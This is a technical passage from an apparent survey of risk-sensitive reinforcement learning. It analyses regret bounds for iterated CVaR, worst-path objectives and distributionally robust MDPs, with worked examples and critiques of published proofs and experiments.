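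In the exit example at α = 0.1, the agent moves from the start to the warning state with certainty under β. If the learner overrates the warning state by 0.2 and the safe state by 0.5, the score at the start rises by at most 0.2, because only errors about the worst next states count.

Applying the inequality at every step turns the gap at the start into a sum over the whole episode:

regret in one episode ≤ Σ w̃ₕ(s,a) × (5H/α)√(SL/n), summed over h, s and a.

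Here w̃ₕ(s,a) is the probability of being in state s at step h and taking action a if every transition follows β. Du and colleagues call this a distorted visitation distribution. With three warnings before the choice, the true probability of reaching the choice is 0.001 and the distorted probability is 1. The learner therefore collects data at the choice in only about one episode in 1,000, but its errors there count toward the regret as if it reached the choice in every episode.

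To connect the two, the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Over all K episodes,

Σ w̃/√n ≤ √(Σ w̃) × √(Σ w̃/n).

The distorted probabilities add up to 1 at each step, so the first square root is √(KH). In the second, w̃/n equals (w̃/w) × (w/n), where w is the true visitation probability. Each episode adds about w to the expected count, so for each of the SA state-action pairs, the sum of w/n behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and grows only logarithmically. The proof replaces the reweighting factor w̃/w with its largest possible value.

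This ratio is at most 1/w_min, because the probability w̃ is at most 1 and any nonzero w is at least w_min. (If w is 0, so is w̃, because CVaR gives no weight to impossible transitions.) For a state at step h, the ratio is also at most 1/α^(h−1), because each of the h − 1 earlier transitions can increase it by a factor of at most 1/α. Putting the smaller bound under the square root and multiplying everything together gives the theorem.

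The sum of w/n behaves well only after the learner has had a fair number of chances to try each action. Du and colleagues charge up to 2H for each earlier visit, which adds a term that doesn't grow like √K but contains the full ratio instead of its square root:

min{ 1/w_min, 1/α^(H−1) } × (8SAH² ln(5HSA/δ) + 10SAH²).

In the exit example at δ = 0.05, this is about 816,000, which is more than the largest possible regret over the first 270,000 episodes.

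*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) extends the argument to problems that share information between states. It uses the same distorted visitation distribution and Cauchy–Schwarz step, and bounds the ratio by 1/α^(H−1).

### What the experiment tests

Du and colleagues tested ICVaR-RM on an artificial problem with H layers. The first layer contains only the initial state, and every later layer has three states with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4. At each step, one action is safe and leads to the state with reward 0.4 with probability 0.999, and otherwise to the state with reward 0. Every other action leads to the state with reward 1 or the state with reward 0 with equal probability. The basic setting has five layers, 13 states, five actions, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.005. They averaged the regret over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes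 each.

The safe action is the right one under iterated CVaR because it adds 0.392 to the score at each transition, while the gambles add 0. But its mean reward is lower, about 0.4 compared with 0.5 for the gambles.

ICVaR-RM had much lower regret than two other algorithms, EULER and RSVI2. EULER maximises the mean, so the better it learns this problem, the more often it chooses the gambles. Each episode of gambling adds 4 × 0.392 ≈ 1.57 to its regret, or about 15,700 over the whole run. RSVI2 maximises the entropic risk measure, which is higher for the gambles than for the safe action when the risk aversion γ is below about 0.83, and lower when γ is above that. Its result may therefore depend on the choice of γ as much as on how well it learns. We can't judge from these comparisons whether ICVaR-RM explores efficiently, because neither of the other algorithms is designed to maximise the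 score that the experiment measures.

The reported success is also hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. In the basic setting L is about 21.9, so an action's estimated value stays at the cap until the learner has tried the action about 8,760 times. A state's value leaves the cap only when the estimates for all five of its actions have done so, which takes about 43,800 visits, but a state can have at most 10,000 visits in 10,000 episodes. Every value from the second layer on therefore stays at 5 for the entire run, as does every estimate that could influence the choice of route. With the bonus as written, the algorithm would choose actions only by how it breaks ties. The low regret suggests that the experiment used a smaller bonus, or that the tie-breaking happened to favour the safe action.

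Du and colleagues write that the regret of ICVaR-RM increases as α or δ increases, and that this agrees with their theory. But their bound falls as either increases, since it contains 1/α and the logarithm of 1/δ. The best achievable score rises with α, from 1.568 at α = 0.05 to 1.589 at α = 0.15, but a difference of about 1% is too small to explain a clear trend. Either they misstated the direction of the trend or the results contradict the bound.

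The experiment also contains no state like the last of three warnings. The rarest outcome of the safe action has probability 0.001. CVaR at α = 0.05 raises its weight 20-fold, to 0.02, but a mistake there still accounts for only a small part of the score. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether an algorithm avoids tempting gambles, but not of how regret depends on w_min.

*Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (Liang and Luo, 2023) tests two algorithms on a similar problem in which the transition probabilities can differ between steps. Over five runs, the regret of both algorithms levelled off, while that of RSVI2 and a risk-neutral algorithm grew linearly. The same question about the size of the bonus applies here. The first algorithm, UCBVI-DRM, has a first-step bonus that is still above 5 after 2,000 tries of an action,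 many times the safe action's advantage of 0.392. The second, OVI-DRM, had lower regret. It has no separate bonus and instead builds optimism into the estimated transition probabilities.

### Bounds for other nested risk measures

The proof barely depends on CVaR. It needs a one-step risk measure whose change is at most a reweighted average of the change in values, and a limit on the weights. Xu and colleagues use this to cover every measure of the form

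sup over λ of { λ + E[u(X − λ)] },

where u is a concave utility function. They call these optimized certainty equivalents. CVaR is the case in which u has slope 1/α for losses and is 0 for gains. The slope of u at a loss limits the weight on a bad next state, so their bound contains the square root of a product of H − 1 or fewer slopes. For CVaR every slope is 1/α, and the bound is exponential in H.

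The algorithm OCE-VI becomes ICVaR-RM with a smaller bonus when u is the utility for CVaR. At step h, only H − h rewards remain after the current one, so OCE-VI uses (H − h)/α in its bonus where ICVaR-RM uses H/α. This difference matters because the reweighting is largest near the end of the episode, where little reward is left to misjudge.

In general, the size of the bonus depends on u. A more risk-averse agent gets a larger bonus because a score that magnifies bad outcomes also magnifies errors in estimating them. Xu and colleagues point out that such an agent therefore has to explore more.

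Liang and Luo assume even less about the risk measure. They require only that the score change by at most a known constant (the Lipschitz constant) times the change in the distribution of outcomes. For CVaR this constant is 1/α. Their bound multiplies the constants of successive steps without taking a square root, so its exponent grows twice as fast with the number of steps.

The reason is that the two proofs pass errors backwards differently. Du and colleagues average the next step's error under β, whose probabilities add up to 1. Liang and Luo average it under the true probabilities and multiply the result by 1/α, as if every next state could be 1/α times as likely at once. After h − 1 steps, the total weight is 1/α^(h−1) in Liang and Luo's proof and 1 in Du and colleagues'.

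The table compares the bounds for α = 0.1 and w_min = 0.001 when transition probabilities can differ between steps. This adds a factor of √H to the bound of Du and colleagues. Each entry is the factor that multiplies S√(AK), without constants or logarithms.

| Bound | H = 3 | H = 5 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, using α only | 900 | 25,000 | 32 million |
| Du and colleagues, full bound | 900 | 7,900 | 32,000 |
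| Xu and colleagues | 52 | 650 | 214,000 |
| Liang and Luo | 120 | 12,340 | 1.2 billion |

Only the full bound of Du and colleagues avoids exponential growth, and only because w_min stays fixed here. The smaller bonus of Xu and colleagues helps more than knowing w_min at three or five steps, but less at ten. Nothing in the two proofs seems to prevent combining these advantages, since the limit of 1/w_min applies to the distorted visitation probabilities whichever bonus the learner uses.

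Liang and Luo note that UCBVI-DRM reduces to OCE-VI for optimized certainty equivalents, so the better bound applies in that case. They also prove a bound that grows like log K instead of √K, but its coefficient contains the square of the corresponding table entry divided by Δ, the smallest non-zero loss from taking a wrong action once. At α = 0.1 and H = 5, that square is about 152 million.

Bounds for other risk measures also contain exponential factors. For a nested score equal to the mean minus c times the variance, the bound of Xu and colleagues contains (1 + 2cH)^((H−1)/2), which is about 140 at c = 0.1 and H = 10. For the entropic measure, it contains exp(γH²/4). Fei and colleagues had already removed the entropic factor in 2021 by working with exponentials of the values, which turns the recursion into an ordinary average. Xu and colleagues see no way to do the same for a general utility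 function.

The Bernstein bonus that tightened the bounds for static CVaR doesn't carry over easily either. Xu and colleagues explain that a nested value isn't the expected sum of future rewards, so the law of total variance doesn't apply to it. They could build a variance-based bonus for OCE-VI but would still have to assume the largest possible variance at each step, so the bound wouldn't improve.

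Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, change the risk measure to make it easier to estimate. At each step their learner observes N possible next states instead of one, scores this batch with a risk measure such as CVaR or the worst case, and moves to one of the N at random. The objective is the average score over all possible batches. A single batch gives an unbiased estimate of this average, which isn't true of CVaR itself.

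The paper, revised in November 2026, uses d features to describe states and actions and proves a regret bound of order d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K for N of at least 2. The factor N appears because the worst of N outcomes can carry up to N times its normal weight. When the batch score is CVaR, the factor per step is at most N or 1/α, whichever is smaller.

With N = 2, these factors sum to 1,023 over ten steps, far below the corresponding numbers for CVaR at α = 0.1. But the objective is also much less cautious. The worst tenth of a batch of two is the lower value, so the score is the expected value of the lower of two draws. In the running example, the warning state scores 0.81 if the agent continues and the start scores 0.96, whereas iterated CVaR gives 0 for both. Coming close to CVaR at α = 0.1 requires much larger batches. The factor is then up to 10 per step, and the sum over ten steps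 is about 1.1 billion.

Small batches still have some effect in practice. Ruszczyński and Zhang trained an agent to assign eight workers to eight jobs that arrive one at a time. They used batches of two and a score halfway between the mean and the worse outcome. The agent's total reward had a standard deviation about 4% lower than a risk-neutral agent's and a mean about 0.7% lower. They also say that no method can remove exponential dependence on the horizon in general, and cite a lower bound for the entropic measure.

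## Can a better algorithm avoid the cost of hard-to-reach states?

A better algorithm, such as one with a cleverer exploration bonus, can't in general avoid the regret caused by hard-to-reach states. Du and colleagues construct problems in which every algorithm has high iterated CVaR regret because an important state is hard to reach. A simulator that lets the learner sample any state on request removes this regret, as does steep discounting of later rewards, although at low α the agent then gives almost no weight to future rewards.

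### A choice at the end of an unlikely chain

The first of these problems resembles the exit example with several warnings. The learner starts at the beginning of a chain of states. Whatever it does, it moves to the next state in the chain with probability μ, which is above α and below 1/3. Otherwise it leaves the chain, usually for a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. In the last state of the chain, it chooses among A actions. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 0.8 per step or to one that gives 0.2. The probability of reaching the lower-reward state is α − κ under the best action and α under all the others.

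Since μ is above α, the recursion passes the value of the last state back to the start unchanged, as it does with the warnings. If the last state comes after m transitions, H − m − 1 paying steps remain, and a wrong action lowers the score by

0.6 × (H − m − 1) × κ/α.

When α = 0.1, μ = 0.2, m = 3, H = 10 and κ = 0.01, the score is 1.56 with the best action and 1.2 with any other, so planning a wrong action adds 0.36 to the regret in every episode. But the learner reaches the last state in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of episodes. It must try an action about 900 times to tell a 10% probability from a 9% one, which takes about 112,500 episodes. If it plans a wrong action throughout, its regret by then is about 40,500.

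The general bound comes from counting how often the learner sees the last state. Let w = μ^m be the probability of reaching it.

- Over K episodes, the learner reaches the last state about Kw times, so it tries each action Kw/A times on average.
- Each try provides evidence of order κ²/α about whether the action is the best one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The total evidence about an average action is therefore of order Kwκ²/(Aα).
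- If κ is a small multiple of √(αA/(Kw)), this total is too small for a reliable decision.
- The learner then plans a wrong action in a substantial share of its episodes, and each of these adds regret of order Hκ/α.

Multiplying the last quantity by K gives a regret of order

H√(AK/(αw)).

In this problem w equals w_min, so this is the lower bound H√(AK/(α·w_min)) that Du and colleagues state. The bound holds once K is at least of order A/(αw), because κ can't exceed α. With fewer episodes, the regret grows in proportion to K.

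Under static CVaR, a wrong action in the last state would lower the score by at most w times as much. The same calculation would then give H√(wAK/α), which falls as the state becomes rarer.

### How far the bounds are apart

In the second problem that Du and colleagues construct, the chain takes up almost the whole episode. Each of its H − 2 transitions has probability exactly α, which is just enough to fill the worst α of outcomes. The choice comes at the second-to-last step, so only one reward depends on it. The learner reaches the choice with probability α^(H−2), and the same counting argument gives a regret of order

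√(AK/α^(H−1)).

At α = 0.1 and H = 10, the learner sees the choice about once in 100 million episodes.

Even a learner that only has to find a policy within ε of the best, regardless of its regret, needs at least on the order of H²A·log(1/δ)/(α·w_min·ε²) episodes in a problem of the first kind and A·log(1/δ)/(α^(H−1)·ε²) episodes in one of the second kind.

These lower bounds match the upper bound for ICVaR-RM in their growth with K and in their factor for rare states, but the upper bound is still S√(H/α) times the first lower bound and SH√H/α times the second. With S = 20, H = 10 and α = 0.1, it is 200 times the first and about 6,300 times the second.

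Part of the gap in S seems easy to close. Both problems have only one state where the action matters, so their difficulty can't grow with the number of such states. Attaching the tree that Wang and colleagues use for static CVaR to the end of the first chain should add a factor of √S. Deng and colleagues list a lower bound by Xu and colleagues that grows with S, but it is only polynomial in the horizon. The gap in α looks harder to close, because the variance-based bonuses that closed it for static CVaR don't work the same way for nested values.

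### What the lower bound says about w_min

In the first hard problem, every policy reaches the last state with the same probability, so the minimum over all policies equals the maximum. The lower bound therefore shows that it matters how hard a state is to reach, but it can't show that the minimum is the right way to measure this.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose the exit example with three warnings before the choice also has a "drill" action at the start that leads to the last warning with certainty, at the usual step. A learner that needs 50 tries of an action there can now get them in 50 episodes instead of about 50,000. The drill doesn't lower the score, because iterated CVaR already treats the last warning as certain. The 50 tries of continuing add 25 to the regret, compared with about 25,000 for a learner that waits for the warnings. But w_min doesn't change, because it still includes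 the policies that never use the drill.

Details that have no effect on the choice can also change w_min. In the first hard problem, the learner can go directly from the initial state to the states with rewards 0.8 and 0.2, with probability μ each. When κ is small, these direct transitions don't affect the score. Without them, the state with reward 0.2 would be the rarest, and w_min would be about αw instead of w. The problem would be just as hard, but the same lower bound in terms of w_min would be H√(AK/w_min), without the α.

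The second hard problem has a side chain whose transitions are even less likely than α and lead only to good outcomes. The rarest state is at the end of this chain, and making it rarer lowers w_min as far as we like without making the choice harder to learn.

### What a simulator changes

With a generative model, the learner can request 900 samples of each action in the last state of the first hard problem. It no longer has to wait for three unlikely transitions in a row to reach that state, so w no longer appears in the counting argument.

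The same is true of the upper bound. Suppose a simulator provides N samples for every state and action. In the regret proof for ICVaR-RM, the number of tries n then equals N everywhere. Since the distorted visitation probabilities add up to 1 at each step, the gap between the best policy's score and the learner's is at most

(5H²/α)√(SL/N).

The learner needs N of order H⁴S/(α²ε²) to bring this below ε, or S²AH⁴/(α²ε²) samples in total, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee for ICVaR-BPI, converted from episodes to transitions, is this total multiplied by min{1/w_min, 1/α^(H−1)}. The extra factor therefore comes from collecting data unevenly, and estimating CVaR adds only the 1/α².

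Deng and colleagues prove sharper results for learning with a simulator in problems that have no last step. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 1 − 1/D per step, where D is the effective horizon and plays the role of H. Their algorithm, ICVaR-VI, draws the same number of samples for every state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and repeats the CVaR recursion until the values settle. It needs no exploration bonus. The table gives the total number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best, omitting constants and logarithms.

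| Risk level | Enough for ICVaR-VI | Needed by any algorithm in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any α | SAD⁴/(α²ε²) | (1 − α + α/D) × SAD⁴/(αε²) |
| α ≥ 1 − 1/D | SAD³/ε² | SAD³/ε² |

For any fixed α below 1, the two columns in the first row grow in the same way with S, A and D, but they differ by a factor of about 1/α when α is small. At α = 0.1 and D = 10, ICVaR-VI's number is about 11 times the lower bound. The second row is the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning, so mild risk aversion doesn't worsen the rate. For risk levels below the smallest transition probability, Deng and colleagues give a separate bound that doesn't contain α.

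Estimating iterated CVaR can still take many more samples than estimating a mean. The lower bound uses transition probabilities close to α, where a small change in probability can change the value a lot. Suppose a state gives no reward, and at each step the agent has a 91% chance of leaving it for a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. At α = 0.1, the pessimistic probability of staying is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, so under the pessimistic probabilities the agent is stuck for ten steps on average, although in reality it usually leaves at once. With D = 10, the state's value is 4.7. If the true probability of staying is 8% instead of 9%, the value is 6.4. For a risk-neutral agent, the same difference changes the value only from 8.91 to 8.92.

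This sensitivity explains the polynomial scaling in the table. It accumulates over the D steps for which the agent appears to be stuck, but it doesn't grow by a factor of 1/α at each step.

A designer without a full simulator may still be able to start training episodes in chosen states, such as the last warning. That gives the learner data where it needs them most. A learner that must start every real-world episode from the same initial state doesn't have this option.

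### Iterated CVaR as a robust decision process

A robust decision process has an imaginary adversary that chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. The agent maximises its average reward against the worst choice. Iterated CVaR has exactly this form. In the episodic setting, the equation that Deng and colleagues derive from the dual form of CVaR is

Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + min over p̃ of Σ p̃(s′) Vₕ₊₁(s′), summed over s′,

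subject to 0 ≤ p̃(s′) ≤ p(s′|s,a)/α and Σ p̃(s′) = 1.

The adversary chooses separately for every state, action and step, which is what makes backward recursion possible.

In this form, the learner collects its data in one environment and is scored in another. The distorted visitation probability w̃ from the regret proof is the probability of visiting a state in the adversary's environment. Robust reinforcement learning studies the same mismatch when an agent trains in a simulator and then has to work in a world that behaves differently.

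He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure the mismatch with the supremal visitation ratio:

C = sup of w̃/w over all policies, steps and states.

If C = 1,000, some policy visits some state 1,000 times as often in the adversary's environment as in training. He et al. study adversaries limited by three distances between distributions, which are total variation, Kullback–Leibler divergence and χ² divergence. For total variation, the main term of their algorithm's regret is of order √(C·S³AH⁴K). They also prove that, for each distance, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(CK). The bounds therefore match in C and K, but the best possible dependence on S, A and H remains open.

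An experiment tested the effect of C in a problem with three steps, six states and ten actions. It made important states harder to reach in training while keeping the number of episodes fixed. As C rose, the learned policy's performance fell further below that of the best policy.

He and colleagues do not prove these results for the CVaR adversary, but we can easily restate the upper bound of Du and colleagues in terms of C. Their proof replaces w̃/w with a limit on its largest possible value, and C is that largest value. For large K, the regret of ICVaR-RM is therefore at most of order √C × HS√(KHA)/α. The next table compares C with the two limits in the original theorem at α = 0.1.

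| Problem | 1/w_min | 1/α^(H−1) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hard problem, with H = 10, μ = 0.2 and m = 3 | 125 | 1 billion | 125 |
| Second hard problem, with H = 4 and side-chain transitions of probability 0.05 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exit example, extended to ten steps, with a one-in-a-million windfall in the safe branch | 1.1 million | 1 billion | 100 |

C never exceeds the smaller of the two limits. In the last row it is far smaller, because the CVaR adversary never sends the agent towards the windfall. C is also the correct factor in the lower bounds for both hard problems, which are H√(CAK/α) and √(CAK).

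However, it doesn't account for the drill. C is a maximum over all policies, including those that wait for three warnings and then continue, so it remains 10,000 whether or not the drill exists. A better measure might compare w̃ with the highest probability of reaching the state under any policy. Neither paper proves a regret bound in those terms.

### When the adversary can reach states that training can't

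Some robust objectives are even harder to learn than iterated CVaR. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to K. The agent starts in a good state, where the reward is 1 per step, and never leaves it during training. In a bad state, where the reward is 0, one of two actions is more likely to return the agent to the good state, but the learner doesn't know which.

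Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the episode has three steps, and the adversary can move up to 0.1 of the probability at each transition to any state. The adversary then sends the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1. A wrong action in the bad state lowers the score by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04. The learner never visits that state in training, so it can only guess which action is right. In at least one of the two possible versions of the problem, its expected regret is at least 0.02 per episode, however long it trains.

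Iterated CVaR excludes this example because its adversary can only multiply probabilities. The chance of moving from the good state to the bad one is zero in training, so it stays zero at any α. Every policy scores 3, so no policy has any regret.

Lu and colleagues point out that the difficulty remains for their adversary if the bad state can occur in training but only with a tiny probability, such as 2^(−H), where H is the number of steps. With 20 steps, that is about one in a million. A CVaR adversary at α = 0.1 can raise this to only about one in 100,000 at a single transition, so a mistake in the bad state has little effect on the score.

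For iterated CVaR, C is therefore always finite. Once the number of episodes K is large enough, regret grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors, but the K required may be impractically large.

### Where the factor disappears

Lu and colleagues also prove a regret bound without any factor for rare states, in a version of the problem with discounted rewards. They study an adversary that can raise each transition probability by at most a fixed ratio, which is the CVaR adversary when the ratio is 1/α. If each step multiplies the weight of later rewards by α or less, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

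√(min{H, 1/(1 − α)} × H²SAK),

apart from logarithms and lower-order terms.

The discount offsets the adversary's ability to make hard-to-reach states more likely. After h − 1 transitions, the adversary can make a state up to 1/α^(h−1) times as likely as in training, but the rewards from there count for at most α^(h−1) as much. An error in that state therefore affects the score no more than in proportion to how often the learner visits it. In the exit example with three warnings, the discount reduces the effect of a mistake at the choice by a factor of at least a thousand, which compensates for the learner getting a thousandth as much data there.

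Lu and colleagues prove the bound by turning the CVaR adversary into one that moves probability to a new state with no rewards. If this adversary can move 90% of the probability, it replaces the best 90% of outcomes with 0. The worst 10% remain and contribute 0.1 times their average, or 0.1 × CVaR, to the mean. One step against this adversary is therefore the same as one step of CVaR at α = 0.1 followed by a discount factor of 0.1. The learner doesn't have to explore the new state, because no action there earns anything.

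The condition on the discount is equivalent to α ≥ 1 − 1/D, under which Deng and colleagues recover the ordinary rate with a simulator. At α = 0.9, it allows an effective horizon D of up to ten steps. At α = 0.1, a reward after nine transitions counts for at most a billionth of an immediate one, so the result doesn't help an agent that has to avoid a distant catastrophe.

The known bound for problems that share information between states still has the exponential factor, but *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) reports a much larger improvement for other robust objectives. It gives a regret bound of order √(H⁴(1+σ)SAK) for an adversary limited to a χ² divergence of σ. The bound contains no visitation ratio, and the paper states that such adversaries "are not affected by rarely visited states".

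This conflicts with the lower bound of He and colleagues, which also covers χ² divergence. They construct problems with C = 2^(2A) in which every algorithm has regret of at least order 2^A × √K. The same conflict arises in a chain of coin flips. At σ = 1, the adversary can raise a probability from 1/2 to 1. Suppose m heads in a row lead to a choice between a good action and a bad one, and any tails leads to safety. The adversary makes every flip heads, so the score depends entirely on the action chosen. In training, the learner reaches the choice only about once in 2^m episodes, and until then its expected regret grows in proportion to K. The bound of Ghosh and colleagues grows like √K times a power of m, which is far too small when the chain is long. Their lower bound comes from a problem in which a single transition with probability 1/2 leads to the choice, so it doesn't cover cases where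 the important state is rarely reached.

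## What changes when only the worst path counts?

As α tends to 0, both CVaR objectives score a policy by the lowest return that has non-zero probability. A worst-path agent maximises this return. In the exit example, the lowest possible return from the warning state is 0 if the agent continues and 5 if it exits, so it exits. It would still exit if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million.

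*Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) introduced the idea to the field as the minimax criterion, which minimises the highest possible total cost. Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, adapts Q-learning to this criterion. Du and colleagues studied the same objective in terms of rewards and proved regret bounds for it.

The Bellman equations are those of iterated CVaR with a minimum in place of CVaR:

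Qₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + min of Vₕ₊₁(s′) over all s′ with p(s′|s,a) > 0,

Vₕ(s) = max over a of Qₕ(s,a),

where V is again 0 after the last step. Taking the minimum at every transition gives the same result as taking it once over whole trajectories, so the difference between static and iterated scoring disappears. The agent no longer has a reason to change its plan halfway through, and it doesn't need a budget.

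### How small α has to be

The two CVaR objectives reach this limit at different values of α. At a single transition, CVaR equals the minimum when the worst next state has probability at least α. Iterated CVaR therefore equals the worst return when α is at most p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability. Static CVaR averages the worst fraction α of episodes, so it equals the worst return only when α is at most the total probability of that return. In the running example, the thresholds are 0.1 for iterated CVaR and 0.01 for static CVaR.

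| Example | Threshold for iterated CVaR | Threshold for static CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe after nine one-in-ten events in a row | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |
| Two roads, with a 2% crash risk on the fast one | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Drone flight with a 0.5% crash risk on each of 20 transitions | 0.005 | 0.095 |

When only one trajectory gives the worst return, the static threshold is that trajectory's probability, which is the product of its transition probabilities. A long chain of unlikely events therefore makes the threshold tiny. The order reverses in the drone example because the drone can crash on any of 20 transitions, and the probabilities of these crashes add up.

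An agent's choice can change before its score reaches the limit. In the exit example, an agent with iterated CVaR prefers to exit once α falls below 0.2, and an agent with static CVaR does once α falls below 0.02.

### Why the CVaR bounds stop being useful

The regret bounds for both objectives contain 1/α or its square root, so they tend to infinity as α tends to 0. For static CVaR, with returns between 0 and 1, the best rate is √(SAK/α). In the exit example, with six states, two actions and K = 10,000 episodes, this rate exceeds K, the largest possible regret, once α falls below 0.0012. ICVaR-RM also stops working, because its bonus is proportional to 1/α and keeps the estimates at their cap.

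The lower bounds also contain 1/α, but they come from a different hard problem for each α, so they don't imply that the worst-path objective is impossible to learn. In the bandit that Wang and colleagues use, the actions fail with probabilities close to α, so failures become rarer as α falls. Deng and colleagues point out that their hard problems contain bad transitions with probabilities below α. If we keep the problem fixed and lower α below p_min, no such transitions remain, and the lower bound doesn't apply.

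The worst-path objective can be much easier to learn because the learner only has to know which transitions are possible. A CVaR learner at α = 0.1 needs about 900 tries of an action to tell a 10% failure rate from a 9% one. Under the worst-path objective, actions with these two failure rates are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one the learner chooses. An action that never fails is better than both, and a single failure is enough to show that an action can fail. The learner therefore makes a limited number of mistakes on average, however many episodes it plays.

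### How MaxWP learns

MaxWP, the algorithm that Du and colleagues designed for this objective, has no exploration bonus. Before each episode, it runs the worst-path recursion backwards, taking the minimum over the next states it has seen so far:

Q̂ₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + min of V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) over all s′ observed after taking a in s.

It then plays the actions with the highest estimates and records the transitions. If it has never tried an action, the minimum is over an empty set. That minimum is infinite by the usual convention, so an untried action looks better than any other.

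In the exit example, once the learner has tried both actions in the warning state, it estimates the value of exiting as 5. It estimates the value of continuing as 10 until it sees a catastrophe, and as 0 afterwards. While the learner plans to continue, each episode ends in catastrophe with probability 0.01, so it takes 100 such episodes on average to see one. Each of these episodes adds 5 to the regret, so the total regret is 500 on average and stops growing after the first catastrophe.

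These estimates can be too high but never too low. The observed next states are always a subset of the possible ones, so the minimum over them is never lower than the minimum over all possible next states. If the value estimates at the next step are also not too low, then neither are those at the current step. New observations can only lower an estimate or leave it unchanged.

This makes MaxWP optimistic without a bonus. If its estimate for an action is too high, it keeps choosing that action until it observes the missing bad outcome or another action has a higher estimate. Once its estimates are right in every state that the best policy can reach, and it chooses the best action in each, it never goes back to a worse policy, because the estimates for the best actions can't fall below their true values and those for worse actions can't rise. MaxWP can drop a bad action after one outcome that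 is bad enough, without learning everything about that action.

In the exit example, p_min is 0.1, so at α = 0.1 MaxWP also maximises iterated CVaR. It learns which action is better after about 100 episodes, whereas ICVaR-RM still cannot determine this after 10,000. But this shortcut works only if the designer knows that α is no larger than p_min. If continuing led to catastrophe with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, iterated CVaR in the warning state would be 9 at α = 0.1. Continuing would then be the right choice, but MaxWP would still learn to exit.

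### The regret bounds for MaxWP

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of MaxWP is at most of order

Σ H × ln(SA/δ) / (v(s,a) × p(s,a)), summed over all states and actions.

Here v(s,a) is the smallest non-zero probability, over all policies, of taking action a in state s at least once in an episode, and p(s,a) is the smallest non-zero probability of any next state after that action. On average, the learner needs up to 1/v(s,a) episodes to try the action once, and 1/p(s,a) tries to see its rarest outcome. H is the most the learner can lose per episode when each reward is at most 1. For continuing from the warning state, both probabilities are 0.1, so 1/(0.1 × 0.1) gives the 100 episodes in the example. The proof allows about 9,600 episodes for this action at δ = 0.05, so its constants are far from tight.

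The regret bound doesn't depend on K, the number of episodes, but the regret can still be enormous. With three warnings before the choice, discovering the danger takes 10,000 episodes on average. When discovery requires nine one-in-ten events in a row, it takes a billion episodes on average, and until then the expected regret grows roughly in proportion to K.

Like the bound for ICVaR-RM, this one can be too pessimistic. A very good outcome with a one-in-a-million probability makes p(s,a) tiny, even though MaxWP doesn't need to observe that outcome.

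Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two probability factors. Their hard problem again puts the choice at the end of an unlikely chain, here of n states. One action always leads to the state that gives a reward of 0.8 per step, while the other sometimes leads to the one that gives 0.2. The learner can't tell the actions apart until it observes a failure, and if it picks the wrong one, that takes 1/(v × p) episodes on average. The bound covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K on all problems, which excludes an algorithm that always picks the same action.

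The paper's main text gives this lower bound as 1/(v × p), for the state and wrong action that make it largest, while the appendix gives H/(v × p). The problem as printed supports only the version without H. Its initial state can also lead directly to the state that pays 0.2, and the return on this path is low whatever the agent does at the end of the chain. A wrong choice therefore lowers the worst return by only 0.2 × (n − 1), however long the episode is. Removing the direct transition raises this loss to 0.6 × (H − n), which supports the version with H. The two bounds then differ only in the logarithm and in that the upper bound adds up the terms for all states and actions, while the lower bound takes the largest.

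### Ruling out an outcome that hasn't happened

A learner knows an outcome is possible after seeing it once, but no number of tries without seeing it proves that it is impossible. If a next state has probability p, the chance of missing it in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, so reducing this chance to 1% takes about 4.6/p tries.

| Probability of the next state | Tries needed to see it with 99% probability | Episodes needed if one in 1,000 allows a try |
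|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 44,000 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 460,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 4.6 million |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 46 million |

After 46,000 tries without a catastrophe, the learner can be 99% confident that the probability of one is below 0.0001, but it can't rule out a rarer catastrophe.

MaxWP doesn't need an answer to this question because it keeps playing and lowers its estimate if a new outcome appears. In best-policy identification, the learner has to stop at some point and recommend a policy, so it can't correct its estimate later. Du and colleagues left this task for future work because they couldn't construct confidence intervals for a minimum and so couldn't tell when the learner should stop.

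Without further information, no stopping rule can work for every problem. Suppose a learner stops after 10,000 episodes and recommends an action that has always returned 10. In a second problem, identical except that this action has a one-in-a-billion chance of returning 0, the learner never sees the 0 in at least 99.999% of runs. It then stops and recommends the action as before, although the action's worst return is now 0. Stopping later doesn't help, because an even smaller probability would produce the same mistake. Under static CVaR at α = 0.1, the action's score would be only 0.0000001 lower in the second problem, so the recommendation would still be almost as good.

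The learner can stop safely if it knows a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. Deng and colleagues' result for a simulator depends on such a limit. They assume that α is at most p_min and adapt ICVaR-VI by replacing CVaR with the minimum over the next states that appear among the N samples for each state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible next state appears if

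N ≥ (2/p_min) × (1 + 2 ln(SA/δ)).

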